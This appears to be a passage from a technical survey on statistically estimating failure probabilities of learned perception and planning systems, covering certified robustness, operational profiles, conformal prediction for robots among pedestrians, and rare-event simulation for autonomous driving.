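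Recent certified accuracies are much higher on small images. For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for a method from 2020. These radii are sums of absolute changes, which restrict an attacker much more than Cohen and colleagues' measure does. With a limit of 3.0, an attacker can change 300 colour values by 1% each, compared with 17% each under Cohen and colleagues' measure. The new method also replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation, so an assessor would need to know whether the certificate allows for the approximation error.

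### From one image to all images in use

A certificate or an error rate for one image says little about the next image the camera takes. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combined local error rates into a failure probability for a random image in use. They divided the space of possible images into m small cells. If Opᵢ is the probability that the next image falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier gets a random image from that cell wrong, the overall failure probability is

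λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

An invented example with three cells shows how the sum behaves.

| Cell | Share of images in use | Error rate in the cell | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |

The total is 0.0057, or about one error in 175 images. More than half of it comes from cell C, which has 1% of the images. If C actually has 3% of the images and A has 88%, the total roughly doubles to 0.0117.

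To fill in such a table, Dong and colleagues start from a dataset that they assume represents the images met in use. They choose the cell size from the smallest distance between images with different labels, so that all the images in a cell should have the same label. They estimate the shares Opᵢ by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each data point and adds up the bumps. They find the error rate λᵢ by testing random images from the cell, using multilevel splitting where errors are rare. If a cell contains two labels, they set its error rate to 1.

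They tried this on three artificial sets of points in a square. For one set, with 62,500 cells, they estimated λ at 0.004891 and gave an upper limit of 0.004899 at 97.5% confidence. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, but the published limit matches adding 1.96 times the listed variance. If the listed values are variances, the limit should be about 0.009, nearly twice as high. The other two sets show the same discrepancy.

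The image experiments compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to mislead it. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits.

| Network | Error rate on test images | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
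| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the network with ordinary training makes fewer errors on the original test pictures, but the adversarially trained network makes fewer once the tester adds noise. In each CIFAR-10 cell, every colour value varies independently by up to 10% of its range, with all amounts equally likely. A camera in rain or low light doesn't produce noise like this, so which network is safer depends on the kind of variation the system will meet.

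The MNIST estimates are harder to accept. The error rate on the 10,000 test images is 2.35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1% to 2.7%, but the estimate is 0.047%, which is fifty times lower. The weighting is a likely cause. If the dataset represents use, common kinds of image already appear in it more often. For images, Dong and colleagues pick cells around randomly chosen data points and then weight each cell by its estimated frequency, which seems to count the frequency twice. In the three-cell example, this would give the cells weights of 0.81, 0.0081 and 0.0001 and change the result from 0.0057 to 0.0012. When Dong and colleagues weighted the cells equally, the ordinary MNIST network did worse than on the test images, so the low figure does come from the weights.

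### The underwater vehicle and the assumptions

The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and then docks by itself. A YOLOv3 network, a widely used object detector, must recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. Dong and colleagues traced how a wrong label could lead the vehicle too close to an object, and used a fault tree to link the classifier's error rate to the probability of that hazard. They suggest basing the acceptable risk on how well human divers and remote operators have performed, but note a lack of data on this.

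Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability, but it also reduced the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.92 to 0.85. For the docking cage, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.71. On a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs, the overall score fell from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss of this size can outweigh the gain in robustness.

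They list seven assumptions and expect an assessor to justify most of them for each application. The dataset must represent the images met in use, and images must be evenly distributed within each cell. The smallest distance between labels must be known well enough to set the cell size, and each cell must have a single true label. The estimates for different cells must be independent. For high-dimensional data, the random choice of cells must be the main source of uncertainty.

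The remaining assumption is that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. The method relies on this in cells with no labelled data, where it treats the classifier's most common answer as the correct label. That answer can be wrong even when the assumption holds. Suppose a classifier with ten classes is right for 30% of the images in a cell and gives the same wrong answer for the other 70%. It does three times as well as random guessing, but the method picks the wrong label and records an error rate of 30% instead of 70%. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer for every image in the cell, the recorded error rate is zero. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong for a classifier that performs very poorly in some regions.

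### Estimating how often each image occurs

The operational profile is usually the first part of this calculation to fail as images get larger. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels. Splitting each pixel's range in half gives 2^784 cells, about 10^236, but the dataset has only 70,000 images. Almost every cell is empty, and the data can't show which empty cells will occur in use. Error rates are easier to estimate because a tester can generate as many images as needed inside any chosen cell.

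Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the profile after compressing the images with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network turns an image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from them. They use 8 latent variables for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for the underwater vehicle, whose images each contain 196,608 colour values. They fit the density to the latent variables, decode each data point into a clean image, and test the classifier on noisy versions of that image.

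Eight dimensions are still a lot for a density estimate. Dividing each variable into ten intervals gives 100 million boxes, and 70,000 images can occupy at most 0.07% of them. The kernel estimate fills the gaps by smoothing, which relies on a guess about the shape of the distribution. That guess matters most for rare images.

The compression can also remove the cause of the failures. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the picture as a whole, so it is penalized little for losing a detail that covers only a few pixels. Dong and colleagues observe that their reconstructions keep the essential features of the objects and blur the less important background. But the autoencoder may also blur a distant swimmer or a thin cable. Suppose images of clear and slightly murky water produce the same latent variables and decode to the same clear image. If the classifier fails on 1% of clear images and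 40% of murky ones, and 5% of images in use are murky, the true failure rate is about 3%, but tests around the decoded image would give 1%.

The stated uncertainty accounts for neither problem. For images, the variance formula covers only the random choice of cells, and Dong and colleagues assume that errors in the profile are negligible. They also concede that developers often collect training data in balanced proportions so that the network learns every class well, and that such a dataset doesn't represent use. They propose reweighting the data using expert knowledge or records from similar products, and updating the profile during operation. The profile needs no labels, so a vehicle can easily collect the images for it.

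### Named situations

Another way to reduce the number of dimensions is to describe images by conditions that people can name. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operational design domain into situations such as "rainy, night" and count successes and failures separately for each. They tested a YOLOv12 detector on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes labelled by weather and time of day. They measured recall, the share of people in the images that the detector finds.

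| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

People in fog at dawn or dusk make up fewer than one in 1,000 of the total, so they barely affect the overall figure. The estimate of 0.250 includes a weak prior equivalent to one extra success and one extra failure. A Clopper-Pearson interval for the raw count of 5 out of 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, and even this assumes that the 22 people are independent cases rather than several from the same foggy street.

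An operator can reweight the counts for each situation to match local weather records, without estimating a density over images. The counts also show where to collect more data. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations in the proportions found in the dataset, the estimated recall stayed at 0.653, but their measure of uncertainty was 21 times higher than for the single pooled count. It rose because some situations had little data and because it is uncertain how often each one occurs.

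The method treats every person within a situation as equally likely to be missed, although Herd and colleagues point out that failures may cluster, for example among people in dark clothes at night. Adding more conditions soon leaves some situations with no data. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the validation images. Herd and colleagues also warn that a network's performance can drift over time, and that the combined estimate can't cover conditions nobody foresaw.

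### Images chosen by an attacker

All these failure probabilities assume that images are drawn at random from the operational profile. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) defend this assumption in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, arguing that real inputs come from non-adversarial distributions and that demanding correct answers for every possible change is too strict for practical networks. They propose instead to require robustness with a probability of at least 1 − ε. That is reasonable for fog or sensor noise, but not for an attacker, who chooses images to cause errors.

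In their MNIST experiments, Dong and colleagues also ran DeepFool, a program that searches for the smallest change to an image that misleads a network. It misled the ordinary network with an average change of 0.198, well inside the limit of 0.3 that defines a cell. Many cells must therefore contain an image that the network gets wrong, even where random sampling would hardly ever find one. Around one digit, the estimated probability of an error was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, yet DeepFool misled the network with a change of 0.315, just outside the cell.

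Geometry explains much of the difference. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Random noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 0.25 × √150,528, or 97, but typically moves the image by only about 0.25 in any direction fixed in advance. An attacker who knows the direction of the nearest error can make the whole change in that direction. For the same reason, smoothing with noise of length 97 can certify a radius of at most 0.95 with 100,000 samples.

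Webb and colleagues accept that their estimate may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary, because the dangerous images can have a probability of exactly zero under the sampled distribution. Randomized smoothing covers an attacker's changes only within the certified radius. A sticker that fills 1% of an ImageNet image and shifts the colours there by half their range is a change of length 19, far beyond 3.0, the largest radius in the ImageNet results. An attacker who stays within the radius can still make the classifier useless by causing it to abstain. The smoothed classifier estimates the most common class from a limited number of noisy copies of the image, and it abstains when the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues note that a change just inside the radius can bring the two leading classes almost level, so that the classifier abstains most of the time.

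## A robot among pedestrians: planning with conformal prediction

A robot that shares a pavement or road with people has to predict where they will walk, and some of its predictions will be wrong. Conformal prediction uses a sample of past errors to calculate a margin that a new error exceeds with at most a chosen probability. This margin determines how much room the robot leaves around each person, whereas in the earlier cases engineers used sampling to find out how often a system failed.

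In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) used the method to plan paths around simulated pedestrians. Their predictor was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. The guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate the network is, although a poor predictor needs a wider margin.

### From prediction errors to a safety margin

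The engineer records many people walking and keeps some of the recordings out of the network's training. For each of these held-out walks, the network predicts a position, and the engineer measures how far the person actually was from it. These k distances are the calibration errors. For a miss rate of δ, the margin is the p-th smallest of them, where

p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 calibration errors and a miss rate of 5%, p is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the margin is the 190th smallest error.

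To prove this, we rank the new person's error together with the 199 others, from smallest to largest. If it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places, it has a probability of 190/200, or 95%, of being among the 190 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the margin.

The argument requires the 200 errors to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but successive errors during a single walk usually aren't, because someone who has just strayed from the predicted path is likely to still be off it a moment later. Each held-out walk therefore contributes only one error to the margin for a given time step.

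The planner then treats each person as a disc around the predicted position, with the margin as its radius. If the robot must stay 0.5 metres away from people and the margin is 0.6 metres, it plans to stay 1.1 metres from the predicted position. It then keeps the required distance even if the person is up to 0.6 metres closer than predicted.

A path has many time steps, and a 5% miss rate at each could add up to a large risk. Lindemann and colleagues divide the total permitted miss rate, δ, by the number of steps, T. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, so it stays within δ. With 20 steps and a δ of 5%, each step gets 0.25%. With 2,000 calibration errors, the margin is then the 1,996th smallest error, or the fifth largest.

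Predictions get less accurate further into the future, so a plan fixed at the start needs very wide margins for its later steps. Lindemann and colleagues let the robot replan at every step and carry out only the first action of each plan. This reduced the average value of the objective the planner minimises, which penalises high speeds, from 414 to 367.1. The guarantee assumes that the planner can find a path outside all the margins at every step. In a dense crowd there may be no such path, and the theorem doesn't cover what the robot does then.

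### The simulated crossings

In a simulation with three pedestrians and 20 time steps, 498 of 500 test walks (99.6%) stayed within the margins throughout, compared with the required 95%. The method is conservative because it adds up the miss probabilities across time steps, so a person who strays for five steps counts five times.

The researchers also simulated a car at an intersection with four pedestrians, using the CARLA driving simulator. The car came within the safety distance of a pedestrian in one of 100 runs. The one-step predictions were within the margin 99.985% of the time, above the required 99.83%.

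Lindemann and colleagues present the single violation as confirmation of their theorem, which permits violations in 5% of runs. But they changed the method in three ways. Because they had few calibration walks, they divided the 5% by 30, although each run lasted 60 steps. Added over all 60 steps, the permitted rate for a whole run is 10%. They also used the smallest margin found at any time for each prediction distance, and they let the planner violate its constraints slightly when it could find no other solution. The theorem doesn't cover the last two changes, so it is safer to treat the 100 runs as an ordinary test. One violation in 100 gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval with an upper limit of about 5.4%.

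### The guarantee for one calibration set

The 95% is an average over two random draws, the new walk and the calibration set. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, where they use the method to predict, during a run, whether the system will violate a signal temporal logic formula. But a manufacturer calibrates once and installs the same margin in every robot, and the true coverage of that margin is fixed and may be below 95%.

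Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, give the distribution of this coverage over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. It is a beta distribution with parameters

k + 1 − l and l, where l = ⌊(k + 1)δ⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. For 199 errors and a miss rate of 5%, the parameters are 190 and 10. The mean is 95%, as promised, but 46% of calibration sets give a margin with a true miss rate above 5%. One set in twenty gives a miss rate above about 7.8%.

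An engineer who wants a guarantee for the calibration set actually drawn can choose a higher rank. With the 195th smallest error instead of the 190th, only 2.7% of calibration sets give a miss rate above 5%. The engineer can then claim a miss rate of at most 5% with more than 95% confidence. Like the bounds in the earlier sections, this covers only the overall miss rate, so the margin could still be too small for every running child if few of the walks are by running children.

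Very low miss rates need a great deal of data. The rank p can't exceed k, because there is no (k + 1)th calibration error. This requires (k + 1)(1 − δ) ≤ k, which simplifies to

k ≥ 1/δ − 1.

A miss rate of one in a million therefore needs at least 999,999 calibration errors. With fewer, the formula gives an infinite margin, and the robot can't move. With exactly 999,999, the margin is the largest error in the set, and there is a 37% chance that its true miss rate is above one in a million. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million errors, which is also the number of clean runs the zero-failure formula requires for a failure probability of one in a million.

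Dividing the miss rate among 20 time steps raises the minimum number of calibration walks to 19,999,999. An engineer can avoid this increase by using only the largest error in each walk for calibration. One margin then covers every step, but it is wider than necessary for the near future, where predictions are most accurate.

A miss doesn't necessarily cause a collision, since the person may be far from the robot or step away from it. The collision rate can therefore be much lower than the miss rate, but conformal prediction doesn't show by how much.

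### Error bounds for a camera, passed to a verifier

Engineers can apply the same method to a robot's errors about its own position. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) bound the error of a perception network by sampling, then pass the bound to a sound verifier. The verifier uses reachability analysis to compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could reach at each time step. It needs an exact model of the vehicle and its controller, but no model of the camera.

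Geng and colleagues divide the possible states into regions and compute a separate error bound for each, because a single bound would have to allow for the worst situation. For each region, they take the largest perception error in each recorded run while the system was in that region, and apply the rank formula to these maxima. The regions' miss rates add up to the permitted total. The verifier then allows any error up to the bound for whichever region the system is in. If all the bounds hold during a run, the run stays within the computed sets, so the sets contain the whole run with probability at least 95%.

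Each run contributes only its maximum error in each region, so errors within a run can depend on each other. The bound still holds if a shadow causes errors on 50 images in a row. The TaxiNet model, by contrast, drew each step's error independently.

Geng and colleagues tested this on the mountain car, with a network that estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel grey-scale image. They blurred the images to imitate sensor noise or poor lighting, and the resulting errors varied strongly with the car's position. They simulated 4,000 runs and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 as a test. They chose the boundaries between regions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. For comparison, they tested an existing method that varies the bound by time step instead of by position.

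| Error bounds | Total width of the reachable sets over 90 steps | Test runs within the bounds | Hours to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116.4 |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 95.4% | 107.3 |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256.0 |
| By time step (narrowest result) | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48.4 |

Seven regions reduced the total width by 21% but took five times as long to verify. When the computed set spans a boundary between regions, the verifier has to follow each possibility separately. With only two regions, the sets were much wider than those of the older method.

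Geng and colleagues count the higher coverage, 95.2% compared with 94.2%, as a further advantage. This difference is too small to show much, because with calibration and test sets of this size, a valid 95% method can easily fall a percentage point below its target.

The blur also appeared in the calibration runs, so the bounds are valid for images with that amount of blur. They may not hold in thicker fog, or with a different controller that takes the car through other positions at other speeds.

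### When people react to the robot

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements don't change how people walk. They consider this approximately true for a cautious car whose behaviour people find normal, but acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a robot comes too close to someone.

The margin itself can change how pedestrians behave. Suppose an engineer records pedestrians near a slow car that keeps well away from them. They walk in straight lines, the prediction errors are small, and the method gives a narrow margin. With that margin, the planner drives closer and faster, and people now stop, hurry or jump aside, so the new errors are not exchangeable with the old ones. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because the margin depends on people's behaviour,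 which depends on the plan, which depends on the margin.

For shifts of limited size, Lindemann and colleagues suggest a robust form of calibration. It covers every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data, measured by an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes the total variation distance. With total variation, an engineer who wants a 5% miss rate and allows for a distance of 0.02 calibrates for 3%, and so uses the 194th smallest of 199 errors instead of the 190th. The guarantee holds for any shift within the limit, but the engineer can't tell from the calibration data how far the robot's behaviour will shift the distribution. If the distance could be 0.05 or more, this calculation gives no finite margin.

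Adaptive conformal prediction changes the margin during operation. The usual rule adjusts the miss rate used in the rank formula after each step:

new rate = current rate + γ × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers the rate and so widens the margin. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses such margins in a planner that blocks unsafe actions as the robot moves among pedestrians.

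The adaptive rule does not assume exchangeability, and it brings the share of misses close to the target over a long period, however people behave. But Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that an average over time is not the guarantee a robot needs. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, for example, the rule lowers its rate by 0.0095 after a miss and raises it by 0.0005 after each step without one, so 19 steps without a miss cancel one miss. A robot that passes one person every 20 steps and misjudges every one of them therefore has a miss rate of exactly 5%. The rule also reacts only after a miss, which may already have caused a collision.

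A third approach is to calibrate on the finished system. Tabbara and colleagues study a controller that switches to a learned safety controller when a calibrated estimate of safety gets too low. They acknowledge that calibration changes when the switch happens, so the system may reach states that differ from those in the calibration data. They therefore hold the switching rule fixed, run the complete system from fresh starting states, and apply conformal prediction again to the results. The new bound accounts for the effects of the system's own behaviour, but it applies only to that version and that distribution of starting states. For a robot among pedestrians, each new version would have to be run near people before it had a bound.

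### Changing the plan in small steps

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues combine fresh calibration with an allowance for how people will react to the next plan. The robot starts with a margin so wide that its first plan is assumed to be safe. It carries out this plan many times, and the engineer calculates the margin q that the observed errors would have required. Before switching to a new plan, the engineer adds the largest change that the switch could cause in a person's path. The new margin r must satisfy

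r ≥ q + κ |r − r_old|,

where κ limits how many metres a person's path can shift for each metre of change in the margin. If q is smaller than the old margin, the smallest solution is

r = (q + κ r_old) / (1 + κ).

In a simulation with one controlled quadcopter and five others, the first margin was 8 metres, q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, it was about 1.02 metres.

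The allowance made a large difference in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The researchers deliberately used a predictor that ignored this reaction. The method met its target of 90% coverage, meaning that the pedestrian stayed within the margin in 90% of runs, as the margin shrank to about 0.78. When the researchers recalibrated after each plan but left out the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds. It also collapsed when they calibrated only once.

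With the quadcopters, every method avoided all collisions, even the methods without the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions among cooperative neighbours, so changing the plan hardly affected them. They also set the shared margin to the largest of the five aircraft's margins, intending safety to hold for all five at once. This gives 90% coverage for each aircraft separately, but the chance that the margin fails for at least one of them could be as high as 50%.

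The guarantee depends heavily on κ, and it assumes that a person with the same intentions will respond to a slightly different plan with a slightly different path. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may not behave like this. If the car approaches a little more slowly, the person may step into the road instead of waiting, and end up several metres from the predicted position. The method allows engineers to estimate the strength of the reaction from data, but the proof uses a true upper limit, which nobody has for real pedestrians.

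Each update also has its own 5% chance of relying on an unlucky calibration set. After 20 updates, these chances add up to 100%, so the theorem can't rule out that at least one of the margins was too narrow. The proof that the margins settle requires κ to be below one third. The quadcopter simulation didn't meet this condition, although its margins did settle.

### Testing the complete interaction

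Another option is to simulate the robot and the person together and count the failures. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) does this for a car that meets someone crossing a road. The car has to work out whether the person is a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and where they are heading. A safety filter overrides any planned action that could lead to a collision or take the car off the road. The car rules out unlikely explanations of the person's behaviour, so it can avoid braking for everything the person could physically do.

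Hu trained the simulated person to cause failures, and the person learned to move in ways that kept the car uncertain. In 1,000 trials against this person, the filter kept the car safe 94.3% of the time, compared with 77.7% for a filter that ignored what the car could learn about the person. The car completed its task in 99.8% of the trials, compared with 37.6% with the other filter.

For the formal bound, Hu sampled 20,000 starting states that the filter classified as safe by a small margin, and 438 of the runs failed. The calculation uses the binomial formula behind the Clopper-Pearson interval, though Hu describes it as conformal prediction. It gives a safety probability of at least 97.34%, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the bound is wrong.

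In 338 of the 438 failures, the car had wrongly ruled out what the person went on to do. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether this would happen, and sampled another 20,000 runs from states the classifier accepted. Of these, 107 failed, which raised the bound to 99.21%. In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67% of states. In those states, the car would have to hand over to a human driver or a more cautious filter, and the 99.21% bound doesn't cover what happens after the handover.

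The person reacts to the car within each simulated run, so the count includes those reactions, but only for this one opponent. Hu argues that a less aggressive person would typically cause no more failures, and acknowledges that the bound is not a worst-case guarantee over all opponents. The argument is plausible for people who want to avoid the car, but weaker for someone who trips, turns back for a dropped bag or moves faster than the model allows, because the training rewarded the opponent for causing failures within the model, not for behaving like a real pedestrian.

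## A driving system in simulation: estimating the probability of rare crashes

Hu's simulated car failed in about one run out of 50, so 20,000 runs were enough to measure its failure rate. A car that is fit for public roads has to crash far less often. If the crash probability is p, an estimate from n independent runs has a relative standard error (the standard error divided by p) of

√( (1 − p) / (n p) ).

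For a crash probability of one in a million and a relative standard error of 10%, n is about 100 million. At one run per second, this takes just over three years. Under the zero-failure formula, three million clean runs are enough to rule out a crash probability above one in a million, but they can't show how often the car crashes or which of two software versions crashes less. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can estimate such small probabilities with far fewer runs.

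### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, the tester draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for this. Let P(x) be the probability of the conditions x in normal traffic and Q(x) the probability with which the tester draws them. Let I(x) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the crash probability unchanged:

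p = Σ P(x) I(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · I(x).

The second sum is the average of w(x) I(x) over runs drawn from Q, where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is the weight of a run. The tester therefore draws n runs from Q and computes

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is p, as long as Q gives positive probability to every condition that can cause a crash in normal traffic.

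Suppose a car crashes only when the road is icy and the car ahead brakes hard. Each happens independently in one run out of 1,000, so the crash probability is one in a million. The tester makes each happen in half the runs. A quarter of the runs then end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million. If 75 of 300 runs crash, the estimate is 75/300 × 0.000004, which is one in a million. Its relative standard error is 10%, so 300 runs are as precise as 100 million plain ones.

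This tester already knew what causes the crashes. The ideal Q would draw only runs that crash, in proportion to their natural probabilities. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. But constructing this Q requires knowing p, so practical methods search for an approximation.

### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues used multilevel splitting to find misclassified images. In a driving simulation, the stages can be distances to the nearest vehicle. Suppose the gap falls below 5 metres in 1% of runs, then below 1 metre in 1% of those, and 1% of the remaining runs end in a crash. Every crash has to pass through the earlier stages, so

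p = P(gap < 5 m) × P(gap < 1 m | gap < 5 m) × P(crash | gap < 1 m) = 0.01³,

or one in a million. The tester starts with 30,000 runs and saves the state of the simulation whenever the gap first falls below 5 metres. From the roughly 300 saved states, the tester starts 30,000 new runs, in which the other drivers make fresh random choices, and saves the states in which the gap falls below 1 metre. A third set of 30,000 runs starts from these. If all the runs in each stage were independent, the relative standard error would be about 10% after 90,000 runs.

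Like Webb and colleagues' images, though, the later runs aren't fully independent. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, explain that splitting is nearly as efficient as possible when the tester can draw fresh samples directly at each stage. They know of no proof that the standard versions, which alter old samples instead, are efficient.

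### A highway driving policy

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to two complete driving systems, from the sensors to the steering. They simulated a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with the tested car and five others. One system relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and the other also used rendered camera images.

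To model normal traffic, they trained neural networks to imitate drivers in video recordings from the same road. One network drove while a second learned to distinguish its driving from the recordings. They trained several driving networks and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the last layer, so that each run could sample weights that gave a slightly different driving style. Starting positions, angles and speeds also varied at random.

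They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run, and estimated the probability that this time would fall below a threshold. To find a suitable Q, they used the cross-entropy method, which starts from normal traffic. In each round, the program simulates a batch of runs, selects the 1% with the shortest times to collision, and shifts Q towards them, counting each run in proportion to its weight. The next batch contains more dangerous runs, so the selected times get shorter each round until they reach the threshold. In traffic drawn from the learned Q, other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

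The learned traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The table gives some of the estimates with their standard errors.

| System and threshold | Plain sampling, events per million runs | Importance sampling, events per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 0.14 seconds | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| Lidar, 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| Camera, 0.22 seconds | 113 ± 46 | 59 ± 18 |
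| Camera, 0.24 seconds | 432 ± 90 | 190 ± 31 |

For the lidar system, the plain estimates used 1.3 million runs and the importance sampling estimates used 100,000, but the search for Q took another 500,000. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 4.5 in the first row instead of 8.9, so importance sampling didn't help there. It did help for the camera system, where the search took only 20,000 runs and the final estimates used 50,000. With 70,000 plain runs, the standard error in the third row would have been at least 29, compared with 18 for importance sampling.

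Seven of the eight published importance-sampling estimates are lower than the plain ones, two of them (in the second and fourth rows) by about 2.5 standard errors of the difference. The comparisons overlap, since a time below 0.19 seconds is also below 0.20, but chance still seems an unlikely explanation. The learned traffic may have rarely produced some kinds of dangerous events.

None of these figures is a crash probability. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the car, which counts sideswipes more readily than head-on impacts. If the centre is 2.5 metres behind the front bumper, a head-on impact at 10 metres per second happens when the measured time to collision is still 0.25 seconds, so it doesn't count as an event at any threshold in the table.

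### Traffic trained to test the car

A weight in a traffic simulation is a product over every decision that the other drivers make:

w = Πₖ P(uₖ | sₖ) / Q(uₖ | sₖ),

where sₖ is the traffic situation at step k and uₖ is what the other vehicles do next. Such products can vary enormously. With ten decisions per second, a 20-second run has 200 factors. If each factor is independently either 0.8 or 1.25, with an average of 1, the weight has a variance of about 17,000 after 200 decisions. If the tester changes only two decisions and leaves the rest natural, the variance is about 0.10. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* gives this variance as the reason why importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenarios.

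In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues therefore proposed changing natural traffic only at a few moments. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose those moments. At each step, the network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. All other vehicles behave as they do in recorded traffic. The network's reward depends on how much it reduces the variance of the crash estimate. Since most moments contain no information about crashes, the team cut them out of the training data and joined the critical moments together. In the basic experiment, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

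The team counted the runs needed for a 90% confidence interval extending 30% either side of the estimate. Plain sampling needed 190 million runs, and the trained traffic needed 91,000 on average. For a 25-kilometre drive, the numbers were 1.7 million and 1,800. These counts exclude the runs used for training, but when the team tested a second driving model in the same traffic without retraining it, they again needed only about a thousandth as many runs as plain sampling.

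The next experiment used a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks with virtual vehicles around it. The estimate reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Plain sampling would have needed more than 20 million tests on each.

To check the method in the basic experiment, Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million runs in natural traffic, and the results agreed. At a crash probability of 1.58 in 10 million, these runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the 95% interval from this check extends roughly a third either side of its estimate. The check could reveal a large error, but not the omission of a type of crash that makes up a tenth of the total.

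One version of the method greatly underestimated the crash rate, even though its network caused more and more crashes during training. In that version, the network learned from runs in the traffic it was currently generating. The team avoided the error by collecting the training data with a fixed traffic policy.

The same Michigan group has since proposed an independent safety test based on the method. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the method with a set of predefined scenarios, similar to a driving test. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, on simulated urban roads. The software failed 8 of the 14 scenario tests and had 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles.

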